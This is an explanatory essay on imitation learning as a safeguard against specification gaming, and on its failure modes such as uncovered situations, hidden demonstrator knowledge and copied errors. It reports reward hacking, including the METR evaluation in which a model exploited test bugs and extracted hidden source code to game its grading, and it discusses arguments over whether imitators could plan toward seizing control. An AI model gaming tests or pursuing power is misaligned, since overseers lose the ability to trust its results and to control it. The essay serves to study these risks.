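# Failure modes of imitation learning as a safeguard against specification gaming

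## What imitation is meant to prevent

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task using recordings of someone else doing it. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the example of ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988 that learned by mimicking human drivers. Engineers have since applied the idea to helicopters, robot arms and video games, and most of the training behind today's language models is also imitation. They usually choose it because good behaviour is often far easier to demonstrate than to write down as a score. Imitation also appeals to people who work on AI safety because it gives the system no score to maximise. Systems that learn by maximising a score often find ways to earn it that nobody wanted.

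### Specification gaming

Specification gaming is satisfying the literal objective that designers gave a system without achieving what they intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples when they wrote *Specification gaming* (2020). In one, designers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the robot flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

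OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the most famous case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Human players see the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its average score was about 20 percent higher than that of human players.

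The game's points were a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the true reward, which is what the designers want. Here, they wanted a fast finish. When the objective is a reward signal, as in CoastRunners, or an automatic grader, specification gaming is also called reward hacking.

Ten years later, much more capable systems do the same with the tests that measure them. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through its suite of software tasks. The suite contains over 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR sums up performance as a "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a human would need for it, that the model completes half the time. On some tasks the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting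 bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard practice, it estimates a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these estimates robust and notes that prompts and the wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It tested a finished model and did not trace the cheating to any stage of training. But the estimate changes more than twentyfold depending on how evaluators score the exploits,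 so using that grader as a training signal without catching them would reward the model for cheating.

### Copying a demonstrator

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The demonstrator, which theorists often call the "expert", is the person or AI system whose behaviour the recordings show. A rollout is one run of a policy in its environment, where each action affects the next situation. The horizon, written H, is the number of steps in a rollout and is unrelated to METR's time horizon. In the boat race, a situation is what is on the screen, an action is a movement of the controls, and a rollout is one race.

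Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe behaviour cloning as the dominant way to learn from a fixed set of demonstrations. It turns imitation into ordinary supervised learning, the kind of training in which a model predicts a known answer from an input. Someone records n rollouts of the demonstrator. Each is a list of situations x and the actions a that the demonstrator took in them, with no rewards attached. Training then searches the set Π of policies that the system can represent and picks

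$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi(a_h^i \mid x_h^i).$$

The imitator is the candidate policy with the highest total score across all recorded situations. In each situation, a policy's score is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the action the demonstrator took. If the demonstrator braked and the policy gave braking a probability of 0.9, that step adds about −0.1 to the total. A probability of 0.01 adds about −4.6, and a probability of zero adds minus infinity, so the total heavily penalizes a policy for ruling out something the demonstrator did. Since the probabilities in each situation add up to one, giving more probability to other actions leaves less for the recorded one.

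Foster and colleagues judge an imitator by a reward function it never sees, on which it should do nearly as well as the demonstrator. They do not assume that the demonstrator itself performs well.

Behaviour cloning is easy to confuse with two related methods. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same kind of recordings, but it infers a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour and trains a policy to earn that reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator, because the system tries things out, receives a reward for its own rollouts and shifts towards whatever earned more. Cloning and inverse reinforcement learning are closely related. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) rewrote one inverse method as behaviour cloning plus an extra term that accounts for how each action affects later ones.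 If the weight of that term is zero, the method is the same as plain cloning.

### The same method in language models

A language model is also a policy. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a rollout is a complete response. The environment only appends each token to the text. In Sun and van der Schaar's example, the text begins as "The color of the sky". The model outputs "is", the situation becomes "The color of the sky is", and the model then outputs "blue".

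Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a set of prompts with example responses and raises the log-probability of each token in those responses. This is the formula above with tokens as the actions. Several papers state the equivalence explicitly, including *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which defines SFT as behaviour cloning on expert demonstrations. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, has the same objective, and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the text. Wulfmeier and colleagues therefore count most language model training as imitation.

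Distillation, in which one model learns to copy the outputs of another, looks different at first. The textbook version compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's for every token in the vocabulary and minimises the KL divergence between them, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows how SFT falls out of this in two moves. Comparing the whole vocabulary at every step is expensive, so let the teacher write a token y and use only that token, which gives an estimate that is right on average:

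$$\log \pi^{\text{teacher}}(y) - \log \pi^{\text{student}}(y).$$

Training the student cannot change the first term, so drop it. What remains is minus the student's log-probability for the teacher's token, and minimising that is supervised fine-tuning on text that the teacher wrote. (In on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, class that as imitation too, of the kind where the learner can consult the demonstrator about situations the learner itself has reached.)

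A team that fine-tunes a model on example answers is using imitation learning, even if the team calls it something else. If another model wrote the answers, that model is the demonstrator.

### The case for imitation as a safeguard

OpenAI proposed imitation as a remedy in its post on the boat race. The vast majority of humans would try to complete the course, so a system that learned to imitate them would too.

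Reward hacking requires a score that the system can raise through its own behaviour. Behaviour cloning on a fixed dataset provides no such score, because the imitator does not act in the environment during training and cannot change the recorded actions. It also cannot discover exploits by trying them. A reinforcement learning agent steering a boat in a game may stumble into a lagoon, collect points there and learn to return. An imitator never visits the lagoon during training. Any probability it gives to turning in is taken from the demonstrator's actual steering, which lowers the likelihood that training maximises, however many points the turn would have scored in the game.

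This depends on the recordings being fixed. If designers instead reward a system for agreeing with a person's live choices, they reintroduce a score, which the system can raise by making the person easier to predict.

There is also a theoretical reason to look for something other than a better score. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. They give the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. Switching from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so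 the pair is hackable. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy and lower the true reward, so the pair is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, even careful design cannot produce a useful unhackable proxy. A pair of rewards is unhackable there only if one of them is trivial, valuing every policy the same, or if the two rank all policies identically, in which case the designers have already written down the true ranking. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function points in one direction in the space of those frequencies. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Looking only at nearly optimal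 or nearly deterministic policies does not help, since those sets still leave room to move in every direction. Finite sets of policies, by contrast, always admit some non-trivial unhackable proxy.

Skalse and colleagues concluded that in practice one must limit the available policies, control the optimisation, or pursue approaches that do not optimise a reward, such as imitation learning. They also stressed that their definition is strict, perhaps too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Their result supports imitation only indirectly, by giving a reason not to trust any written score under unlimited optimisation. They did not analyse how imitation itself can fail.

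In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023), Gleave compared how likely various training schemes are to produce a system that exploits the helper models meant to train or check it. He rated the risk as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward and low to medium for imitation, in which he included behaviour cloning and supervised fine-tuning. The closest thing to reward hacking in imitation, he wrote, would be overfitting to the dataset, "a relatively benign failure mode". Overfitting means learning the accidents of particular demonstrations along with the pattern in them. Developers can easily check for it by keeping some demonstrations out of training and testing whether the imitator predicts them much worse than the rest.

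Gleave called his ratings subjective and added two reservations. Training might still produce a system with its own objectives, and that system could work against others, such as the tools people use to inspect it. Imitation also reaches only around human performance, so developers rarely use it alone.

### What the case assumes

As argued above, an imitator gains nothing by gaming a score. Three more things must be true for it to do what its designers want.

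A recording shows what the demonstrator did but not which actions were important, and the objective in behaviour cloning weights every step equally. Suppose a recorded drive has 1,000 steps, of which 999 are routine and one is an emergency stop. An imitator that gives the right action a probability of 0.99 on each routine step and 0.01 on the stop gets a total log-probability of about −14.6. Another that gives it 0.97 on every step, including the stop, gets about −30.5. Behaviour cloning favours the first, which will almost certainly fail to brake. The imitator with the better score is the worse driver, even though neither has gamed the objective. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised related objections in his essay *Against mimicry*. The problem shrinks with enough data and a flexible enough model, since a perfect copy would get both kinds of step right. Real imitators are imperfect,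 though, and the objective does not steer their errors away from the important steps.

The demonstrator's behaviour also has to be worth copying. OpenAI's remedy for the boat works because most people try to finish the race. If the recorded players had been after points, cloning would have reproduced the boat's circling in the lagoon. Distilling from a model with GPT-5.6 Sol's habits would likewise reproduce that model's exploits, because the objective gives the tokens of an exploit as much credit as the tokens of an honest solution. Imitation also copies milder flaws. Sriraman and colleagues point to typos and inconsistencies in human text, and to occasional mistakes by teacher models.

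Finally, an imitator that matches the demonstrator in training has to keep matching it in use. The recordings contain only situations that the demonstrator's actions led to, but once the imitator is in control, its own actions determine what it sees. A boat that drifts slightly wide of the demonstrator's line may reach a position that appears in no recording, and its next move may take it wider still, which is how compounding error starts. An imitator can also match the recordings by relying on something that accompanies the demonstrator's actions without causing them. Researchers call this causal confusion, and a high log-probability on the recordings does not rule it out.

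## What matching a demonstrator leaves undecided

A machine can rarely copy a person exactly, because its body, senses and knowledge are different. The people who build an imitator therefore have to decide which inexact copy they would accept. Maximising the log-probability of the recorded actions can select a copy that nobody wants, even though it seems like a neutral way to choose.

### When an exact copy is impossible

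In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, Paul Christiano starts from the main attraction of a copycat AI, which is that it "never does anything you wouldn’t do". He thinks several common objections are less serious than they look. For example, a person may be bad at a task that suits machines, but the imitator could copy a person who works with the help of another AI. He takes the objection about differences in ability most seriously.

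In his example, a person trains a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials she stacks them successfully in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in a way that looks almost the same as her failures. Its designers presumably want it to stack slowly, but by many natural definitions of the "best" copy, it should fail every time.

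The KL divergence gives one such definition. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The result is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, and is zero only when P and Q are identical. The human's probabilities for the three outcomes are 0.95 for a fast stack, 0 for a slow stack and 0.05 for a collapse.

Under KL(robot‖human), a robot that always fails scores ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0 nats. One that always stacks slowly scores ln(1/0), which is infinite, because the human never stacks slowly. Even an occasional slow stack makes the divergence infinite.

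Behaviour cloning corresponds to the opposite order, KL(human‖robot). With plentiful recordings, maximising the log-probability of the human's actions is the same as minimising this divergence. Every possible robot now scores infinity, because none can stack fast. To compare them, suppose that each robot's policy gives a probability of one in a million to any outcome it would otherwise never produce. The robot that always fails then scores

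$$0.95\,\ln\frac{0.95}{10^{-6}} + 0.05\,\ln\frac{0.05}{1} \approx 13.08 - 0.15 = 12.93.$$

The first term is the same for every robot, so only the second varies, depending on how much probability the robot assigns to collapsing.

| Robot's behaviour | Chance of doing what the human does in a given trial | KL(robot‖human) | KL(human‖robot), with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 | 12.9 |
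| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% | 0.25% | infinite | 13.1 |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | infinite | 13.6 |

Lower divergences are better, so the robot that always fails scores best on all three measures. Christiano also mentions a judge who tries to tell the robot from the human. If the judge sees one trial, equally likely to come from the robot or the human, the best strategy is right 97.5% of the time for both of the first two robots, so this test does not favour the useful one either.

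All these measures treat the outcomes as unrelated labels, so a slow stack is no closer to a fast stack than a collapse is. If designers instead count fast and slow stacks as the same outcome, "stacked", the divergence between the robot in the second row and the human is zero. That works if speed is unimportant, but it would be a bad choice for a robot lifting parts off a hot plate, where an extra seven seconds could ruin them. Choosing the labels means deciding what is important about the task, which is much like writing a reward, and designers can make the same mistakes.

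Christiano suggested going back to maximisation. Designers could infer the human's goal and train the robot to achieve it, or have a rater score how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He called this response sensible and the only one that people really understood at the time, though he still hoped to repair direct imitation. Both versions again train the robot to maximise a score, which it could game.

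### Situations nobody recorded

Even an imitator with all the demonstrator's abilities has to act in situations that the recordings do not cover. Suppose a shop trains an imitator on a clerk who handles refund requests. Requests can be small or large, with or without a receipt, and from an account that the shop has flagged for possible fraud or from an ordinary one. That makes eight kinds of request. The clerk can pay, refuse or refer the request to a manager. The recordings contain five of the eight kinds:

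| Request | Ordinary account | Flagged account |
|---|---|---|
| Small, with receipt | pay | pay |
| Small, without receipt | refuse | no recording |
| Large, with receipt | pay | no recording |
| Large, without receipt | refuse | no recording |

A policy that always treats the same kind of request the same way picks one of three actions for each of the eight kinds, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 such policies. The recordings fix five of the choices and leave three open, so 3³ = 27 policies fit the recordings perfectly. Each of the 27 gives every recorded action a probability of one, so behaviour cloning rates them equally. Suppose the clerk would never pay any of the three missing kinds. Only 2³ = 8 of the 27 policies never pay them either, and the other 19 pay at least one.

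A million more recordings of the same five kinds of request would not reduce the number of policies that fit, and adding detail to the input increases it. If the input also shows whether the customer is abroad, and every recorded customer was at home, there are 16 kinds of request and 11 of them have no recording, so 3¹¹ = 177,147 policies fit.

Gaps like these are common because good demonstrators, and the organisations around them, prevent certain situations from arising. The shop's software might send the three missing kinds straight to a fraud team. Careful drivers brake early, so recordings of them contain few skids. An honest accountant's files don't show her turning down a bribe if nobody has ever offered her one. When the record does show a demonstrator refusing to do something, cloning makes that action less likely, but most of what she would refuse to do never comes up.

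In cases the demonstrations don't cover, the imitator's behaviour depends on its inductive bias, which is the tendency of its training method to favour some of the policies that fit the data over others. Many methods favour simple rules. Paying claims that have a receipt and refusing those that don't is a simple rule that fits all five recorded decisions. An imitator that learns this rule will also pay large claims from flagged accounts if they have receipts, though the clerk would have referred them to a manager.

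Reinforcement learning with a bonus for every satisfied customer would push the imitator towards paying flagged accounts. Cloning adds no such pressure, but it does not rule out these payments, and a fraudster who tries different requests may find one that triggers a payment.

### What the demonstrator knows

Recordings can also mislead when the demonstrator knows something that the imitator does not. Suppose a company trains a model on transcripts of doctors giving advice. Each doctor had the patient's chart open, but the transcripts leave it out. One patient in ten is allergic to penicillin. The doctors never ask about allergies because the chart lists them.

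If nothing else in the transcripts hints at an allergy, the best possible imitator recommends penicillin 90% of the time and an alternative 10% of the time, at random. It never asks about allergies, and it sounds as sure as the doctors did. It recommends penicillin to 90% of allergic patients, or 9% of all patients.

The general rule is a standard identity in probability. If x is what the imitator sees, a is its action and h is the hidden information, then

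$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_h P(a \mid x, h)\,P(h \mid x).$$

Drawing an action from the left-hand side is equivalent to drawing a chart at random, given what the imitator sees, and acting as if it were the patient's real chart. The imitator's probabilities of 90% and 10% are accurate, but the patient does not see them and hears only one sentence of advice in a doctor's confident tone.

A difference in skill has the same effect, even when the demonstrator and the model have the same information. An accountant who is good at mental arithmetic seldom uses a calculator. A model that imitates her but is worse at arithmetic will use one just as seldom, and will guess the answers she worked out in her head.

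A demonstrator with less knowledge than the model trains it to hedge, to request facts it already has, and to use a calculator for sums it could do without one. This is usually less dangerous than overconfidence, but it wastes effort and can lead developers to underestimate the model. A model trained on demonstrations from many people may be overconfident in one subject and hedge needlessly in another.

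Developers could try to give the model everything the demonstrator knew, but this is difficult because people rely on a lot of background knowledge without noticing it. Leaving something out also produces no warning. Testing on held-out demonstrations, the usual check for overfitting, does not reveal the omission, because those transcripts lack the charts too, and the model predicts them as well as any model could.

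### Errors learned from error-free text

Language models face this problem on a huge scale during pretraining, because the people who wrote the training text knew many facts that can't be inferred from the rest of it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that a model trained on such text can produce hallucinations (plausible falsehoods stated with confidence) even if the text contains no errors. They published a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in 2026.

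Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, judging whether a given text is valid. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error. Half of the test items come from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random from E. A language model can serve as the judge if it accepts a text whenever its own probability for that text is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E. Then

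$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_judge is the share of test items it misjudges. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all the texts it would accept and the total probability the training distribution gives to those same texts.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. It may accept an error, which means the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its weight in the test, 1/(2|E|). Or it may reject valid texts, which means the model gives very low probabilities to things people actually write. If δ is small, the model still gives the rejected texts about as much total probability as the training distribution does. The valid texts among them can contribute at most |V|/|E| to that total, so the rest must go to errors.

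The result is informative only when three conditions hold. Errors must far outnumber valid texts, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong for each right one. The judging task must be hard, so the bound is weak for spelling, which follows patterns a model can learn. And δ must be small. Kalai and colleagues treat a small δ as a weak form of calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies. Training to predict text tends to make δ small, because if the model's total probability for the texts it accepts were too high or too low, scaling those probabilities together would improve its training score.

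A second theorem covers facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, where knowing one person's tells you nothing about another's. It uses the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that appear exactly once in the training data with an actual answer, divided by the number of training examples N. For a question c with |E_c| possible wrong answers, the theorem states that with probability at least 99%,

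$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Kalai and colleagues summarise this with an example: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. But the correction terms can lower this bound considerably. If δ is zero, the bound is 18.0% with 100 million training examples and 7.7% with a million. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 0.90, so the bound is uninformative. The theorem therefore applies much more to pretraining than to fine-tuning on a few thousand examples.

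Alan Turing devised a good estimate of the chance that the next item in a sample will be new, which is the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. So if many birthdays appear only in a single obituary, many more people's birthdays probably do not appear at all. The model has learned that a date usually follows "was born on", so it supplies one even for someone missing from the data, with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

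Some evidence supports the theory. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, and capitals appear repeatedly in training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which varying the novelty of the training data changed the hallucination rate as the theory predicted. References to books and articles fit the theory less well, because models often invent them even though they tend to appear many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The singleton rate sets a minimum for one source of error, and other sources can add to it.

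*Innovation* (2026) separates two consequences of an earlier version of the theorem (Kalai and Vempala, 2024). The first is that a calibrated model must hallucinate at least sometimes if the missing mass, the total probability of facts absent from the training data, is larger than a small error term. The second is that the missing mass approximates how often the model hallucinates. A larger collection of text should therefore reduce the rate if it covers more of the facts people ask about.

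A model can still avoid hallucinating. One that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that only recites its error-free training text, but both match human writing poorly. Kalai and colleagues point out that, when the bound applies, a model that makes no errors cannot be calibrated in their sense. To avoid errors, an imitator therefore has to depart from its demonstrators by declining to answer in places where they knew the facts and answered.

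Developers can teach a model to say "I don't know" in later training, but that training usually involves a score, and many scores reward guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, guessing can only raise the score. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

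Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state the penalty for a wrong answer. They tried this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a simple safeguard where the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. On the ordinary accuracy score, the safeguard lowered the model's result from 0.71 to 0.61. They then stated in each question that abstaining would earn half the credit of a correct answer, which gives the model the same incentive to abstain as deducting one point for a wrong answer and giving zero for abstaining. When they scored the answers with that deduction, the safeguard raised the result from 0.46 to 0.55.

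### Whether a copied planner becomes a better planner

People plan, so a model that predicts their decisions well may have to plan too. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) worried that the model might learn to plan differently and more dangerously. He argued that a flexible model biased toward simple explanations should learn something close to the process behind human decisions, but is unlikely to learn it exactly. For example, a person might look only a limited number of steps ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, and the model might learn the same kind of planning without the limit. Such a planner could pursue resources or influence because they help with almost any goal.

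The refund example has the same structure. If every recorded task takes ten steps and nothing after the tenth step affects the outcome, a planner that looks ten steps ahead and one that looks ahead without limit may take identical actions in every recording. They would differ only on longer tasks. If the unlimited planner is also simpler to describe, a preference for simplicity favours it.

Krueger was unsure how serious the problem was. He noted that a model might copy a human well enough that its mistakes in copying would be relatively harmless, and that developers could rule out planning by restricting the kinds of model they use.

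In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) answer six arguments, including Krueger's, that an advanced imitator of humans might cause human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they did. In their view, an advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well, whereas an AI that took control and let humanity die out would be "an extremely poor imitation of any human" and easy to tell from one.

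Cohen and Hutter argue against Krueger that training would expose the better planner. A predictor has to account for all of its data, and no human action looks like the work of a planner that would take over the world just to make sure it achieves its goal. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is very far from that. The predictor could model people as planning normally in most situations and perfectly in a few, but that explanation would be cumbersome. It would also be hard to assemble a dataset of only perfect plans by accident, because people generally cannot tell which plans are perfect. An advanced learning algorithm will probably make any small change to the model that improves its fit to the data.

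Matching human demonstrations is a strong safeguard against a planner that seizes power at every opportunity, because such a planner would predict human behaviour badly from the start of training. It is a weaker safeguard against milder errors. A model that plans about as well as a person but has a slightly wrong goal, or looks somewhat further ahead, could match nearly all the demonstrations. Training might also pass through a stage in which a network has learned to plan but not yet learned the limits on human planning, and a developer could stop training at that stage.

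Krueger assumes that a small error in copying a planner can cause a large difference in behaviour once the situation changes. Cohen and Hutter assume instead that an advanced imitator stays accurate in situations unlike any in its data, including one where it could take control. No human has ever had that option, so the historical record cannot show how many people were unwilling to take over the world and how many were merely unable to. Neither side offers an experiment. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2025), Cohen and Hutter themselves, with other colleagues, report a problem with relying on Bayesian imitators, which weigh many explanations of the demonstrator at once, to restrain reinforcement learning.

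Their claim about extinction is also narrow, since an imitator could be safe by that standard and still pay every fraudulent refund request that includes a receipt.

### Before collecting demonstrations

Designers should first decide which differences from the demonstrator they can tolerate. For the block-stacking robot, they need to write down that a slow stack is acceptable and a collapse is not, then choose labels or a training method that reflect this. They also need to decide what the imitator should do when it knows less than the demonstrator. If it will not see the patient's chart, they have to decide whether it should ask, abstain or guess. They then need demonstrations from doctors who cannot see the chart either, since only those doctors will show it how to ask for what is missing.

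Designers also need to decide how the system should handle cases that nobody has recorded. By default, the learner's inductive bias determines this. Designers can instead add a written rule, such as referring any unfamiliar request to a manager, which picks out exactly one of the 27 refund policies. The rule takes up the manager's time, and it works only if the system can recognise an unfamiliar request. This is easy when requests are described by three yes-or-no details, but much harder when they contain photographs or free text.

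The shop could also stage the missing situations by giving the clerk invented requests from flagged accounts and recording what she does. Her first answer would cut the 27 policies to nine, her second to three and her third to one. A real system has far too many possible situations to stage them all, so designers would have to start with those where a wrong action does the most harm.

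## Errors, shortcuts and deception copied from people

After designers decide whom to record and in which situations, they have to check what the recordings contain. Suppose a used-car dealer trains a model on chats between its sales staff and buyers. Buyers often ask about the brakes, and four salespeople, each selling a different car, reply, "The brakes are fine." Anna has tested them and is right. Ben tested them but misread the gauge. Carla never tests brakes, because nobody checks whether she does. David knows the pads are worn out but wants the commission.

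Behaviour cloning treats these four chats identically because the question and the reply are the same in each. Only the state of the car and what each person knew about it distinguish Anna from the others, and the recordings contain neither.

Longer chats might contain clues that David is lying. Perhaps he changes the subject whenever a buyer asks for the service history, and a flexible model could learn to recognise his style. But the model gets a better training score by using that clue to predict David's next lie than by leaving the lie out.

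Ben made a mistake, because he meant to tell the truth but didn't. Carla took a shortcut by skipping work her employer wanted done. David deceived the buyer by trying to make her believe something he knew was false. An imitator can copy all three behaviours, but remedies that work for mistakes like Ben's may not work for lies like David's.

### Misconceptions and buggy code

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely under the model's training data. It contrasts these with errors that come from a failure to learn, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 answering 14,812 when asked for 1,241 × 123 (the answer is 152,643). A model that learned its training data better would make fewer such arithmetic errors but should produce more imitative falsehoods. Imitative falsehoods are already in the training text, whereas the invented birthdays in the previous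 section can come from error-free data.

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, covering 38 categories including health and law. The best model they tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Because "no comment" counted as truthful, they also measured how often answers were both false and informative. The model gave such answers to 42% of the questions, and the person to 6%.

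The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but unhelpful answer, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

While writing 437 of the questions, Lin and colleagues threw out any that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which could have made that model look worse than the smaller ones. But larger GPT-Neo/J models also did worse than smaller ones, and no questions had been chosen to defeat them. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the wording does not explain most of the failures. However, these results are from 2021 and from models with little training beyond imitation.

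*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI fine-tuned on public code from GitHub. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors, Codex wrote buggier code than it did after a clean prompt, even though it was capable of better. The gap grew with model size, and adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Chen and colleagues thought confusion caused by the bugs was unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub is full of buggy code.

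Later tests suggest that copying is only part of the explanation. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four models on finishing partly written programs. On one set of problems, they solved 41% to 55% on the first attempt when the existing code was sound, 3.9% to 9.3% when there was no existing code, and only 0.5% to 3.1% when the existing code contained a potential bug. In about 90% of the failures, the models did not react to the bug, which is more like failing to notice a mistake than imitating it.

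The problem persists in newer models. Zhang, Li and Liu (2025) found in *LLMs are Bug Replicators* that on bug-prone code, models wrote correct and buggy completions about equally often. Existing methods for cleaning up the output did not significantly reduce the error rate.

*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow a false rule when several examples in the prompt fit it. Its 3,500 test items cover seven subjects, including physics and history. Each item presents a pseudoscientific rule, gives examples that follow it and asks a question whose textbook answer differs from the rule's. Among answers that matched either the textbook or the false rule, the share matching the textbook was 55.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and between 13.6% and 44.8% for five other recent models.

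Those scores need some caution because a user who gives several consistent examples often wants the pattern continued, and the prompts only hint that the rule doesn't apply, for instance by presenting it as a personal theory. The examples are also in the prompt, not in the training data. The Qwen3 base models allow a cleaner comparison with the 2021 results because they have had no later training to follow instructions. The largest one Li and colleagues tested was better than the smallest at picking up a pattern, but not at judging whether to follow it. Accuracy at learning from valid examples rose from 44.9% in the smallest to 72.3% in the largest, while the share of textbook answers fell slightly, from 27.6% to 24.1%.

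### When errors cancel

An imitator of many people does not have to reproduce their mistakes at the rate they made them. Developers can set a "temperature", τ, which changes the learned probabilities before the model picks an answer:

$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}.$$

The table assumes a perfect imitator, which at temperature τ = 1 samples each answer as often as people gave it. Lower temperatures favour the common answers, and as τ approaches zero the model always picks the most likely one. Whether lowering the temperature helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed.

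| What the demonstrators answered | Right at τ = 1 | Right at τ = 0.5 | Right when picking the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% right, the rest spread evenly over 10 wrong answers | 70% | 98% | 100% |
| 20% right, the rest spread evenly over 40 wrong answers | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| 40% right, 60% share one misconception | 40% | 31% | 0% |

The right answer can be the most common one even when most people are wrong. In the middle row, four people in five are wrong, but they are split among 40 different wrong answers, so the right answer is still the most common. In the last row, twice as many people are right, but one misconception is more common than the right answer, so picking the most likely answer gives the misconception every time. More data from the same people wouldn't change this.

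Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that this cancelling can make an imitator better than everyone it copied. They first proved that, if every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the answer in every situation, sampling from an exact copy of the group cannot beat its best member, because the copy's expected score is the average of the members' scores. Lowering the temperature removes this limit, because it works like a majority vote.

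To test this, they trained small models to predict moves in online chess games, using only games by players rated below a cap. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the players' ratings or the rules of chess. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. Lowering the temperature to that level in the 1000-cap model raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. Much of the gain came from relatively large improvements in a small number of positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonable moves until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways.

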